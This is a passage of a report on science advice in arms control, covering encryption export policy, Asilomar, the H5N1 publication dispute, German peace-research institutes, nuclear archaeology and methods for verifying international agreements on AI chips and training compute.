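The fourth condition is the hardest to satisfy, since officials have to know what every other capable laboratory is doing. Even for the few projects that met all four conditions, the panel preferred contract terms to secrecy. Under such a contract, the funding agency could have 60 days to ask for changes to a paper, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel said the government should consider classifying work it funds if that work would clearly lead to a military product soon. It also doubted that the NSA's voluntary review would suit other fields.

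In 1985 Reagan adopted much of this advice in a directive that left unclassified basic research unrestricted as far as possible. The panel had given him a workable rule, and its members were hard to accuse of ignoring military needs. But the rule covered only research, and by then companies were putting encryption into products.

### The 1996 committee

In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept copies of the keys for the police. Companies and privacy campaigners objected strongly, and in November Congress asked for an independent study of encryption policy. The Defense and Commerce Departments paid for the study.

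The National Research Council chose 16 members whose distrust of one another made them wonder at first whether they could agree on anything. The chairman, Kenneth Dam, was a law professor. Hellman served alongside Ann Caracristi, a retired NSA official, and Benjamin Civiletti, a former attorney general. Others came from Citicorp, Bell Laboratories, Digital Equipment, the RAND Corporation and a consortium that handled medical data. Several members had possible financial conflicts, but the council reviewed these and decided that none of the members had a direct and substantial stake.

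Thirteen of the committee's members had full security clearance and received secret briefings, some of them on the intelligence activities of named countries. They concluded that the secret details mattered for particular decisions but that the public could debate the general policy without them. The committee's report had no secret annex. The committee admitted it could not know whether an agency had withheld information, though members with long experience of the agencies had heard nothing that contradicted what they knew.

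This was probably the committee's most useful finding, because defenders of the controls had often claimed that critics would agree if they knew the secrets, and the finding came from people who did know them.

The committee recommended that no law bar any form of encryption inside the United States, and that the government relax export controls in stages without abolishing them. It said products with 56-bit keys should be easy to export. Approved foreign companies could buy stronger products if they agreed to provide readable copies of their data in response to a lawful request. The remaining controls would give the intelligence agencies time to adapt.

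At the time, companies could easily export only mass-market software with 40-bit keys. The National Research Council committee found no analytical basis for that number and thought it was most likely a political compromise. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used one $83,000 computer to test 830,000 keys a second, which would cover all of them in 15 days. He found the right one after eight days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many values, and the same machine would need about 2,700 years to try them all. Yet in July 1998, two years after the committee made 56-bit keys its standard for ordinary commercial use, a specially built machine costing less than $250,000 broke one in under three days.

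### What the controls could and could not stop

Supporters of the controls pointed out that little foreign traffic was encrypted, while critics cited a security company's survey that had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The committee thought both sides were partly right. American firms made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign firms built encryption into general software, so the controls had slowed its use. But few Americans encrypted their messages either, which suggests that lack of interest caused much of the delay. Major powers made their own codes regardless of the controls.

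The committee also looked at brochures and manuals for foreign products and found serious flaws. One British program accepted a single-character key. American products were not necessarily safer, so the number of products on a list was a poor guide to how many would resist the NSA.

Software was much harder to control than equipment. In 1994 officials ruled that anyone could export a textbook containing complete encryption programs, but that a diskette with the same programs needed a licence. Once a diskette was abroad, it could be copied without limit, as could the published weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces. The National Research Council committee concluded that export controls could slow the spread of products but "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge". A treaty with that weakness would have been unverifiable, but export controls could still help a government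 that only wanted to delay the spread.

### The relaxation of 1999–2000

At first, the government followed only part of the committee's advice. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption products from the Munitions List to Commerce Department control, but he exempted them from the rule requiring officials to consider whether similar products were available abroad. In his order, reprinted in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), he claimed that public or judicial review of foreign availability could reveal secrets. Six months earlier, however, 13 committee members with security clearances had said that the debate over encryption could take place in public.

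The administration also favoured products with "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a key. It retreated from this in 1998, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* recounts.

| Date | What became easier to export |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys |
| Late 1996 | Products with key recovery |
| 1998 | 56-bit products generally, and stronger ones for insurers and foreign subsidiaries of US firms |
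| January 2000 | Products with keys of any length, to most private users after a technical review; "retail" products to governments too |
| October 2000 | Most products, to any user in the European Union and eight other countries, without a 30-day wait |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) described the January rules as implementing an approach the White House had announced in September 1999. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) describe a long struggle that the computer industry believed it had won. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, which sold computers abroad, but the government's account is similar. The Bureau of Export Administration wrote that it had been in intensive talks with industry since March 1998 and wanted American firms to keep their lead.

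Commercial demand probably mattered more than existing foreign supply. In January 1996 a government study had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. But online trade was making encryption an ordinary feature of browsers and operating systems, and American software firms made about half their sales abroad. Selling a strong version at home and a weak one abroad was expensive, so many firms sold the weak one in both markets. Over time, this left more room for foreign competitors. Foreign supply had a clearer effect later in 2000, when Washington loosened its rules again to match new European ones.

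The courts added pressure in May 1999, when a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who argued that the government could not require a licence to publish source code. The court later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government could no longer count on winning.

The 1996 committee gave the companies a respectable argument, but there is little sign that it determined the outcome. The government ignored the committee's advice on 56-bit products for two years and then went well beyond it. Enforcement remained weak. The Bureau admitted that some transfers were hard to detect, and one firm told it that internet sellers could not verify who their buyers were.

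### Asilomar

Biologists had meanwhile tried regulating themselves. By 1973 they could join DNA from different species, and some worried about accidentally creating a dangerous organism. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide when to resume. They agreed that most work could go ahead in laboratories whose safety measures matched the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait.

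The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this advice into guidelines in 1976. It could enforce them by withdrawing funding, and in 1981 it took grants away from Martin Cline, a Californian doctor who had broken the rules in treating patients in Italy and Israel. Private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Asilomar is often held up as a model, and researchers did stop work before anyone was harmed. But the scientists were judging their own field, with little public involvement, and the organisers left deliberate misuse off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. A voluntary pause among academics was not designed to detect such a programme and could not have done so.

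### The influenza papers

After the anthrax letters of 2001, deliberate misuse became the main concern. A National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink recommended a permanent advisory board, and in 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. Its voting members came from outside the federal government, but the NIH ran its office.

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams submitted papers on whether H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted to *Nature*. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. That November the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials would share those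 details with people who needed them. The board's recommendation was not binding, and the government could only ask the journals to follow it.

Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta before the advice came. Reviewers and colleagues had also seen the papers, and nobody could say how many copies existed.

In January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but the pause lasted a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting of mostly influenza specialists favoured full publication after a delay and found no practical way to share the missing details. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, now with revised papers, which made clear that some press reports had exaggerated the danger, and new arguments that the results would help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Members also received a secret intelligence briefing.

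They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared within three months.

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had voted against Fouchier's paper, complained to the NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. He said the board had heard from researchers with an interest in publication but not from enough independent experts on the risks. The NIH denied any bias, but its position was awkward because it had both paid for the research and organised the board that judged it.

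The papers and the evidence had changed before the board reversed its position, so the reversal does not prove that it gave in to pressure. Its options had also narrowed. American export law exempts published research, but sending details only to selected foreigners might have required licences. With no workable system for sharing the details selectively, members had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the details even from health officials. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his final paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April.

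### From publication to funding

The dispute convinced many officials that they should intervene before a paper was finished. On the day the board met in March 2012, the government told agencies to look for risky projects among the research they funded. In July 2014 the NIH replaced 11 of the board's original members, some of whom had criticised its policies. That October the government paused new funding for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. The board proposed criteria for reviewing such work in 2016, and the health department adopted a review system in December 2017.

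In early 2023 the board recommended covering more pathogens and merging the separate rules. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, and a replacement policy within 120 days. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer. The deadline passed in September without a new policy.

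The order also called for a strategy on research done without federal money, which earlier rules had mostly not covered. Grant conditions do not apply to privately funded laboratories, and most foreign laboratories are outside the scope of American rules. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but has no system for reviewing research.

Trump assigned White House officials and agency heads to write the new policy and gave the board no formal role. Congress had written the board into law in December 2022, so a president cannot abolish it on his own, as Nixon did with his science committee, but he can still reject the board's advice.

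## Research institutes that combine natural and social scientists

Mixed research institutes employ natural and social scientists for years, unlike the panels on encryption and influenza research, whose members had other jobs and met for a few days at a time. Germany has tried to sustain such work since the 1980s, but an official review found in 2019 that the country was running out of natural scientists who could do it.

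### Two incomplete answers

Suppose a state declares that it has produced 100 tonnes of plutonium and invites others to check. A physicist can work out which measurements would test the figure and how large the error would be. But a physicist cannot use physics to predict whether the state would let inspectors take the samples, or how other governments would respond to a discrepancy too small to prove anything. Political scientists study those questions, but they may design an agreement that depends on a measurement nobody can make.

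Physicists also tend to want more data, but in Coe and Vaynman's model more data can prevent a deal by exposing the inspected state's forces. Other mistakes come from assuming that technology alone determines what happens. In an article on anti-satellite weapons, Arne Sönnichsen and Daniel Lambach say that people who fear an arms race in space often argue as if the technology alone would cause it. The article appears in *Interdisciplinary Contributions to Natural Science/Technical Peace Research*, a journal issue edited by Reuter, Altmann and colleagues (2020). In the same issue, Matthias Schulze finds that cyber arms control has achieved little, both because compliance is technically hard to verify and because governments lack the political will.

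A mixed institute has natural and social scientists work on a problem together from the start. Senior staff usually hold joint appointments, for which a university and an institute choose a professor together. The university provides students, laboratories and standing among physicists, and the institute provides political scientists as everyday colleagues. Doctoral students can learn from both, and some also work with officials. *Empfehlungen zur Weiterentwicklung der Friedens- und Konfliktforschung* (2019), the review by Germany's Council of Science and Humanities (Wissenschaftsrat), praises the Foreign Office for involving doctoral students in its work.

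The Wissenschaftsrat found that even institutes that recruit from several disciplines usually carry out each project within a single discipline, partly because they lack the time and money for interdisciplinary projects.

### German physicists from 1984

In 1957 eighteen leading nuclear physicists publicly opposed nuclear weapons for West Germany, but for decades few of their successors worked on disarmament professionally. Altmann, a physicist who took part, dates the change to 1984 in his short history *Germany*. That year the Volkswagen Foundation, a private funder of research, began to give fellowships to a few physicists from the peace movement, and from 1988 it supported three groups.

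| Group | Members | Work |
|---|---|---|
| IANUS, Darmstadt | Physicists, mathematicians, biologists, economists, ethicists | Checking and disposing of nuclear material, models of strategic stability, detecting biological agents |
| Bochum Verification Project, later also in Dortmund | Mainly physicists | Sound, ground-vibration and magnetic sensors for checking limits on military vehicles and aircraft |
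| CENSIS, Hamburg | Physicists, computer scientists, mathematicians | Automatic analysis of aerial images, models of strategic stability, assessing new military technology |

Of the three groups, IANUS (Interdisciplinary Research Group in Science, Technology and Security) came closest to being a mixed institute, although Altmann's list of its disciplines does not include political science. It was also the only one to receive continuous university or state funding, though the amount was limited. In 1996 the groups formed an association, FONAS, which briefed politicians, officials and journalists in the capital twice a year.

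Public funding was unreliable. Germany's federal government ended a special programme for peace research in 1994, against the advice of the commission that ran it. A new government resumed funding after the 1998 election, but the first natural science projects lasted little more than a year. In 2000 the government created the German Foundation for Peace Research with 50 million marks (about €25.6 million) in capital, and projects had to be funded from the returns. Altmann wrote in 2002 that the field most needed a few professorships, and Hamburg filled the first in 2006.

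### The 2019 review

The research ministry asked the Wissenschaftsrat for the review in December 2016, at parliament's request. The Wissenschaftsrat questioned 35 institutions, which supplied most of its figures. It counted 32 professorships at 21 universities dedicated at least partly to peace or conflict research, and estimated that well over 250 researchers worked in the field.

Three specialised institutes outside the universities employed 95 researchers in mid-2017. Nearly half worked at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), which had a core budget of €4.04 million that year. IFSH in Hamburg had a core budget of €1.76 million, and a centre in Bonn had €1 million. Project grants were additional.

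The field was well equipped by international standards, at least for political scientists, who held about half the professorships and the top posts at all three institutes. The Wissenschaftsrat found a glaring loss of expertise on its natural science side, where Germany had long been among the leaders. Specialists had retired, and their employers had mostly abolished the posts or given them to other subjects. Two professorships remained, in Hamburg and Darmstadt, along with a temporary junior professorship in Aachen. Hardly any younger scientists were available.

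Demand for advice was also growing. The Foreign Office had written to the Wissenschaftsrat saying it needed more advice on nuclear and conventional verification, on identifying chemical and biological agents, and on cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. Germany was opening several large centres for cybersecurity, but they worked mostly on technical questions and made little systematic use of social science.

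The Wissenschaftsrat recommended expanding natural science work in at least two places where it already existed. It proposed that each should normally have two permanent senior posts, mostly for physicists and computer scientists, and that institutes outside the universities should fill theirs through joint appointments. *Zur naturwissenschaftlich-technischen Friedens- und Konfliktforschung* (Reuter, Altmann and colleagues, 2020) supported the call for more posts. The Foreign Office's letter is better evidence of the shortage because it came from a user of the advice, whereas all four of the paper's authors worked in the field and could hope to benefit.

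### The cluster in Hesse

The largest response so far is the *Cluster for Natural and Technical Science Arms Control Research (CNTR)*, a joint project of PRIF, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Giessen. PRIF lists the Foreign Office as its funder and January 2023 to December 2026 as its funding period.

Two of the cluster's groups each have two leaders from different disciplines. The computer scientist Christian Reuter and the political scientist and economist Niklas Schörnig lead the work on new military technologies, such as hypersonic missiles and autonomous weapons. The chemist Peter Schreiner and the political scientist Una Jakob lead the work on biological and chemical weapons. Lawyers study the treaties. Since 2024, the partners have also produced the annual *CNTR Monitor*, which covers new developments in technology and arms control.

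In June 2024 the physicist Malte Göttsche moved from Aachen to a new professorship that PRIF and TU Darmstadt had set up together. He belongs to the physics department and leads PRIF's Science for Nuclear Diplomacy research group. TU Darmstadt's *Research for nuclear arms control* presents the post as a direct result of the 2019 review. Göttsche had held the junior professorship in Aachen, so the appointment gave him a better position but did not add a new person to the field.

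All the cluster's subjects involve AI. In PRIF's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Mean for Arms Control?* (2023), staff members explain what each of them contributes. For example, a specialist in genetics and bioengineering looks at the risks of new biotechnology, while a computer scientist studies how arms control could regulate AI in weapons. The article suggests that machine learning could help analysts to tell earthquakes from nuclear tests or to evaluate images from inspections. These ideas are plausible, but the article does not report any tests of them. It leaves open whether AI would help to verify limits on autonomous weapons, because states have not agreed on any limits. Researchers who want to study the most advanced models also depend on companies for access.

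PRIF's description of the cluster mentions no funding after December 2026. The professorship has the best chance of lasting because it belongs to a university department, but the university says only that the Foreign Office is paying for it "initially". The research groups depend more directly on the grant. The Wissenschaftsrat warned in 2019 that temporary projects could not secure this expertise.

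### What graphite remembers

Göttsche's group works mainly on nuclear archaeology, the reconstruction of past fissile material production. The method grew out of the joint Soviet–American study of warheads. The physicist Steve Fetter, who had written about the Black Sea measurements with von Hippel, named it in 1993. PRIF's *Doing Research Today for the Arms Control of the Future* (2024) explains that the group counts material instead of warheads because a warhead is small enough to hide almost anywhere, while plutonium comes from reactors, which are hard to hide and change physically as they run.

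Many military reactors used blocks of graphite to slow down neutrons. Even very pure graphite contains traces of boron, in two forms. Boron-10 readily absorbs a neutron and turns into lithium, while boron-11 hardly reacts. The ratio of the two therefore falls as the reactor runs:

R = R₀ e^(−σΦ), which gives Φ = ln(R₀/R) / σ

R₀ is the natural ratio, about 0.25, and R is the ratio in the sample. Φ is the fluence, the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons, and is roughly 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ square centimetres for slow neutrons. If the ratio in a sample has dropped to 0.05, the fluence was about 4.2 × 10²⁰ neutrons per square centimetre. At four times that fluence, almost no boron-10 is left, so for older reactors analysts use titanium, which changes much more slowly.

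The same neutrons turned uranium in the nearby fuel into plutonium. Analysts take samples from many parts of the reactor, simulate its operation on a computer, and calculate how much plutonium corresponds to the fluence they found. In the 1990s American scientists tried this on a closed power reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales, whose history was well documented, and their estimate came within a few per cent of the records.

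The calculation is uncertain because one fluence can correspond to different amounts of plutonium. If the operators left fuel in the reactor for a long time, some of the plutonium split before they removed it. Simulations predict the traces that a known operating history would leave, but several histories can leave similar traces. PRIF's researchers therefore also search archives for operating records and study spent fuel, whose mixture of elements depends on how the operators ran the reactor. Uranium enrichment plants are harder to reconstruct because they leave fainter traces.

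Suppose the final estimate of a country's plutonium is 100 tonnes, give or take 2%. The uncertainty is two tonnes, enough for 250 bombs at the eight kilograms per bomb that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes. For a country with 50 kilograms, the same percentage is one kilogram, well short of a bomb. Physicists can reduce the error, but governments have to decide whether they could accept the possibility of 250 hidden bombs, and the answer depends on how many bombs the other side admits to having.

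Graphite measurements also show a reactor's exposure to neutrons, but not what the reactor was used for. It may have generated electricity for decades while its plutonium stayed in the spent fuel, where it can't be used for a bomb until someone separates it. To learn what happened to the plutonium, inspectors have to see the separation plants, the waste and the records. They also need to watch the graphite being drilled, because otherwise the host country could give them samples from somewhere else. The United States and Britain have published the size of their plutonium stocks, but several nuclear states, including Russia and China, have not.

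Inspections in North Korea in 1992 showed the limits of good measurements when inspectors lack full access. North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion. Inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms. To find out, the agency asked to see two places where it suspected hidden waste. North Korea called them military sites and refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

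Better isotope analysis would not have opened those sites. A state unwilling to reveal its history might still agree to preserve graphite samples and operating records, and decide about disclosure later. That solution is political, but a physicist has to determine which samples are worth keeping. Göttsche argues for doing the research during a bad period for arms control because such methods take many years to develop and must be ready if relations improve.

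### Princeton, Stanford and VERTIC

| Institution | Started | Who works there | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program on Science and Global Security, Princeton | 1974 | Mainly physicists | University and foundations |
| Center for International Security and Cooperation, Stanford | 1983 | Natural and social scientists, traditionally with a director from each side | University, foundations, donors |
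| VERTIC, London | 1986 | Lawyers, scientists, policy researchers | Grants from governments and foundations |

Princeton trains physicists to analyse policy themselves. *Training Scientists for the Long, Global Struggle Against Nuclear Weapons* (Mian and Von Hippel, 2023) describes an apprenticeship in which younger scientists work with senior ones on current nuclear questions. The programme has brought Indian and Pakistani physicists together since 1998, and in 2006 it founded a panel of experts from 16 countries on plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Former members have started programmes elsewhere, and Göttsche worked there before moving to Aachen. Mian and Von Hippel, both physicists, were describing their own programme on a funder's website, so the account is naturally favourable. Princeton's approach avoids having to get two disciplines to cooperate, but it leaves the physicists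 to supply much of the political judgement.

Stanford's centre, founded by the physicist Sidney Drell and the political scientist John Lewis, puts the disciplines on a more equal footing. In November 2010 Lewis returned to North Korea with Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and Robert Carlin, a former American intelligence analyst. Their hosts showed them a new hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. Hecker could judge whether the plant looked real, and the other two had long experience of interpreting North Korean intentions. American officials had suspected an enrichment programme for years, and the visitors could now describe a plant first-hand.

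VERTIC, a small charity with no students or laboratories, helps governments write the national laws that treaties require. It also observed a British–Norwegian project on how to verify the dismantlement of nuclear warheads, where it could be useful because it belonged to neither side. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the state with nuclear weapons and Britain played the inspector, so each country experienced the other's difficulties.

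### Careers, grants and ministries

Universities appoint and promote by discipline. A young physicist who spends five years on verification competes for jobs against people who spent those years on mainstream physics, and in 2019 Germany had only two full professorships for work like this. The Wissenschaftsrat also expected the imbalance between political and natural scientists to grow, because political scientists in senior posts tend to recruit and train more political scientists. Since 2019 the Foreign Office has funded an IFSH project with one natural science module and one social science module. The news that IFSH lists from early 2026 is nearly all about doctrine, alliances, foreign policy and public opinion. This shows which work gets attention first, though it exaggerates the imbalance because news pages usually carry more topical commentary than laboratory work.

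German ministries usually fund projects for two or three years. That leaves researchers time to answer the question in the contract but little time to develop a method or combine results from earlier studies. CNTR's funding lasts four years, which is longer than usual but still only about the length of a doctorate.

The Foreign Office is also the main user of the advice it funds. It can influence the research by choosing what to fund, so it has little need to censor anyone. The political scientist Karl Kaiser warned in 1970 that peace research was in constant danger of serving the policies it ought to examine critically. The Wissenschaftsrat wanted the German Foundation for Peace Research, which has its own capital, to spend at least €1 million a year as a counterweight. Low interest rates had cut the foundation's income, and €1 million is less than IFSH's core budget alone.

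Private money is also risky, because a foundation can leave the field altogether, whereas a foreign ministry will always need some advice on arms control. The MacArthur Foundation has given Princeton's programme more than $18 million since 2001, roughly $800,000 a year, but announced in 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear work.

### Civil clauses

Many German universities have civil clauses, voluntary commitments to do research only for peaceful purposes. In 2024, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the German research ministry called for incentives for civilian and military researchers to cooperate, and a commission of experts that advises the government proposed ending the separation between civilian and military research. That June, the management of DESY, a large physics laboratory in Hamburg, asked whether its own restriction to peaceful research was still appropriate,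 and opponents started a petition.

Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses*, defend the separation of civilian and military research. They argue that military work would take money from civilian research and cut scientists off from colleagues in other countries. Their paper presents only arguments for separation and includes a statement by FONAS, the association that the German disarmament physicists founded.

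The dispute is awkward for mixed institutes because a sensor that recognises a tank can serve a treaty inspector or an artillery officer, so a clause about purpose does not settle which research is allowed. Openness helps verification, because a state is unlikely to trust an instrument that its rival's military developed in secret. But some problems need people who know how weapons work. The British–Norwegian project relied on Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, and the Wissenschaftsrat thought the German defence ministry would gain from closer contact with peace researchers. A rule that allows joint projects if everyone may publish the results seems better than a complete ban or no separation.

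### Evidence of influence

Most of the evidence describes the researchers' advisory work. German researchers have written studies for parliament, briefed ministries, and represented Germany in international bodies and delegations, sometimes as leaders. The Wissenschaftsrat takes this as a sign of trust, and it probably is, but it doesn't show that their work changed any decision. Contact with members of parliament was weaker, although members told the reviewers they highly valued confidential personal conversations.

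Altmann credits German physicists with starting a debate about the fuel for a new research reactor near Munich, which was to run on highly enriched uranium. The reactor opened with that fuel in 2004, but its licence required the operators to switch to less enriched uranium by a deadline, which they missed. The physicists deserve only part of the credit for this condition, because the United States had also been pressing for such changes at research reactors around the world.

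IFSH says that members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed recommendations from its researchers and Princeton's. The treaty did not specify how quickly a nuclear state that joined would have to disarm, so researchers from the two institutions studied how long this would take. In June 2022 the members set limits of ten years for destroying a state's own weapons and 90 days for removing another country's weapons from its territory. The researchers' influence is unusually easy to trace because the governments had to answer a narrow, technical question. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, so neither deadline has yet applied.

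## What can be verified about AI

Scientists advising negotiators on AI in late 2026 have mostly proposals and small laboratory tests to draw on, nearly all published since 2023, whereas the researchers who advised on disarmament deadlines could draw on decades of experience with dismantling warheads. How much verification scientists could promise for AI depends on what the agreement would limit.

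### Four kinds of rule

An agreement could limit how many advanced AI chips a country or company holds, how much computation goes into training a model, what the finished model can do, or what people use it for. Inspectors can count chips, and computation leaves physical traces such as power use. They can learn what a model can do only by testing it, and permitted and forbidden uses can look the same from outside.

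| Limit on | What someone could observe | Who could observe it | How ready the methods are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Serial numbers, sales records, reply times, large buildings | Inspectors, exporters, auditors, intelligence agencies | Inspections work now; remote location checks could follow within about a year |
| Training compute | Power use, data traffic, repeat runs of declared work | A verifier with devices in the data centre | Tests on single chips, but no complete system |
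| Model capabilities | Test results | Evaluators with access to the model | Tests exist; proving to a rival that they covered the right model is still difficult |
| Use | Samples of answers, business records, staff reports | Cloud companies, auditors, whistleblowers | Weak checks now; stronger ones are mostly designs |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined three verification tasks: locating chips, showing that nobody is using known chips for a large training run, and confirming that a test examined the right model. They assumed that a well-funded state would be trying to cheat. Most of the methods they reviewed need years of research before anyone can use them. They were still hopeful, because inspectors inside a data centre can often make up for the missing technology if governments are willing to admit them.

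### Counting the chips

In 2023 the researcher Mauricio Baker looked for lessons in the successes and failures of nuclear verification. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises his conclusion that verifying AI agreements might become no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have already handled, if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods and institutions in advance.

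Tracking AI chips is plausible because so few companies are involved in making them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Inspectors at a few factories could register each new chip and follow it to a data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU* (a GPU is the usual kind of AI chip), Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect such tracking to remain workable even if dangerous models come to need far fewer chips.

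Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Plutonium accounting has the same weakness, because a small percentage error in a large total can hide a dangerous amount.

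*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that could help enforce American export controls within about a year. It rates three as highly effective: visiting the site, asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, and timing how long a chip takes to reply to a message.

The timing method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

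d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. This reveals almost nothing about the owner's work. It depends on the key staying secret, however, and it says little about chips in transit or in storage.

### What a fixed limit catches

Suppose that an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the level above which the United States for a time required developers to report. The number of chips needed for such a run is

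N = C / (T × s × u)

where C is the number of operations, T the length of the run in seconds, s the chip's top speed in operations per second, and u its utilisation, the share of that speed the run achieves. Take a run of 100 days at 40% utilisation, on chips that deliver 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. N is then about 29,000, and the data centre draws about 29 megawatts.

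Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. The number of chips needed to match the original model in 100 days then falls quickly:

| | If efficiency triples each year | If it improves sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| After one year | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| After two years | 3,200 | 800 |

After one year at the slower rate, a developer could build an equally capable model with a third of the forbidden number of operations, without breaking any rule.

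In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Their range was 5 to 14 months, which means efficiency rose by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, with a central estimate of about 2.8. The sixfold case is slightly above that range. They measured how well models predict text, so the computation needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

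Smaller data centres are also harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot facilities down to about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. Below that size, the equipment starts to look like that of an ordinary commercial building. Their estimate rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. If it is right, satellites could find the 29,000-chip data centre today, but after a year of threefold gains, an equally capable one would fall just below the limit. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

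Governments could lower the limit every year to keep up. Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals that set a prohibited level, which already ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. By the formula above, the highest limit corresponds to about 290,000 chips and the lowest to 290. A satellite is unlikely to find 290 chips, so the strictest proposal, which Scher co-wrote in 2025, would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

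### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed scheme, based partly on 18 expert interviews. The scheme covers only computing work that uses thousands of chips for months. A verifier would have to establish that developers produced their declared models as they claimed, that the models have the required properties, that known data centres ran no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. The scheme has six largely independent "layers" of evidence, so that one can fail without undermining the others.

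The first layer uses security features built into the chips. A chip could record which program it ran and on what data, in a way that would reveal any tampering. Such records could eventually give the most exact evidence. But each government would have to trust the companies that design and make the chips, which may be in a rival country, and owners might have to replace chips whose security is weak.

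The second layer consists of network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a related device for the point where data enter and leave the data centre. It calculates a hash of each piece of data, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. The verifier receives only the hashes. Later the verifier picks some at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator has misreported a fraction p of the records, the chance that k random checks will find at least one false record is

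1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of records would fail a check, 3,200 random checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, however many records there are. As with managed access at chemical plants, the operator can prove compliance without showing the verifier everything. Optical splitters let the operator see what the verifier receives, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device should make it very hard to send the results of a forbidden computation out of the building over the network, though it would not stop the computation itself. It also relies on a secure checking facility that both sides accept.

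In the third layer, the verifier reruns samples of the declared work on trusted computers, estimates how much computation all the declared work needed, and compares that estimate with readings from power meters and other physical sensors. Several groups tested parts of this layer in 2026.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their software used five-second recordings to classify the chip as training a model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI. It was right 97% of the time, even for models that were new to it. The researchers then disguised the training in four ways. The software still detected it at least 99% of the time under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% of the time under the fourth until the researchers added a further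 check.

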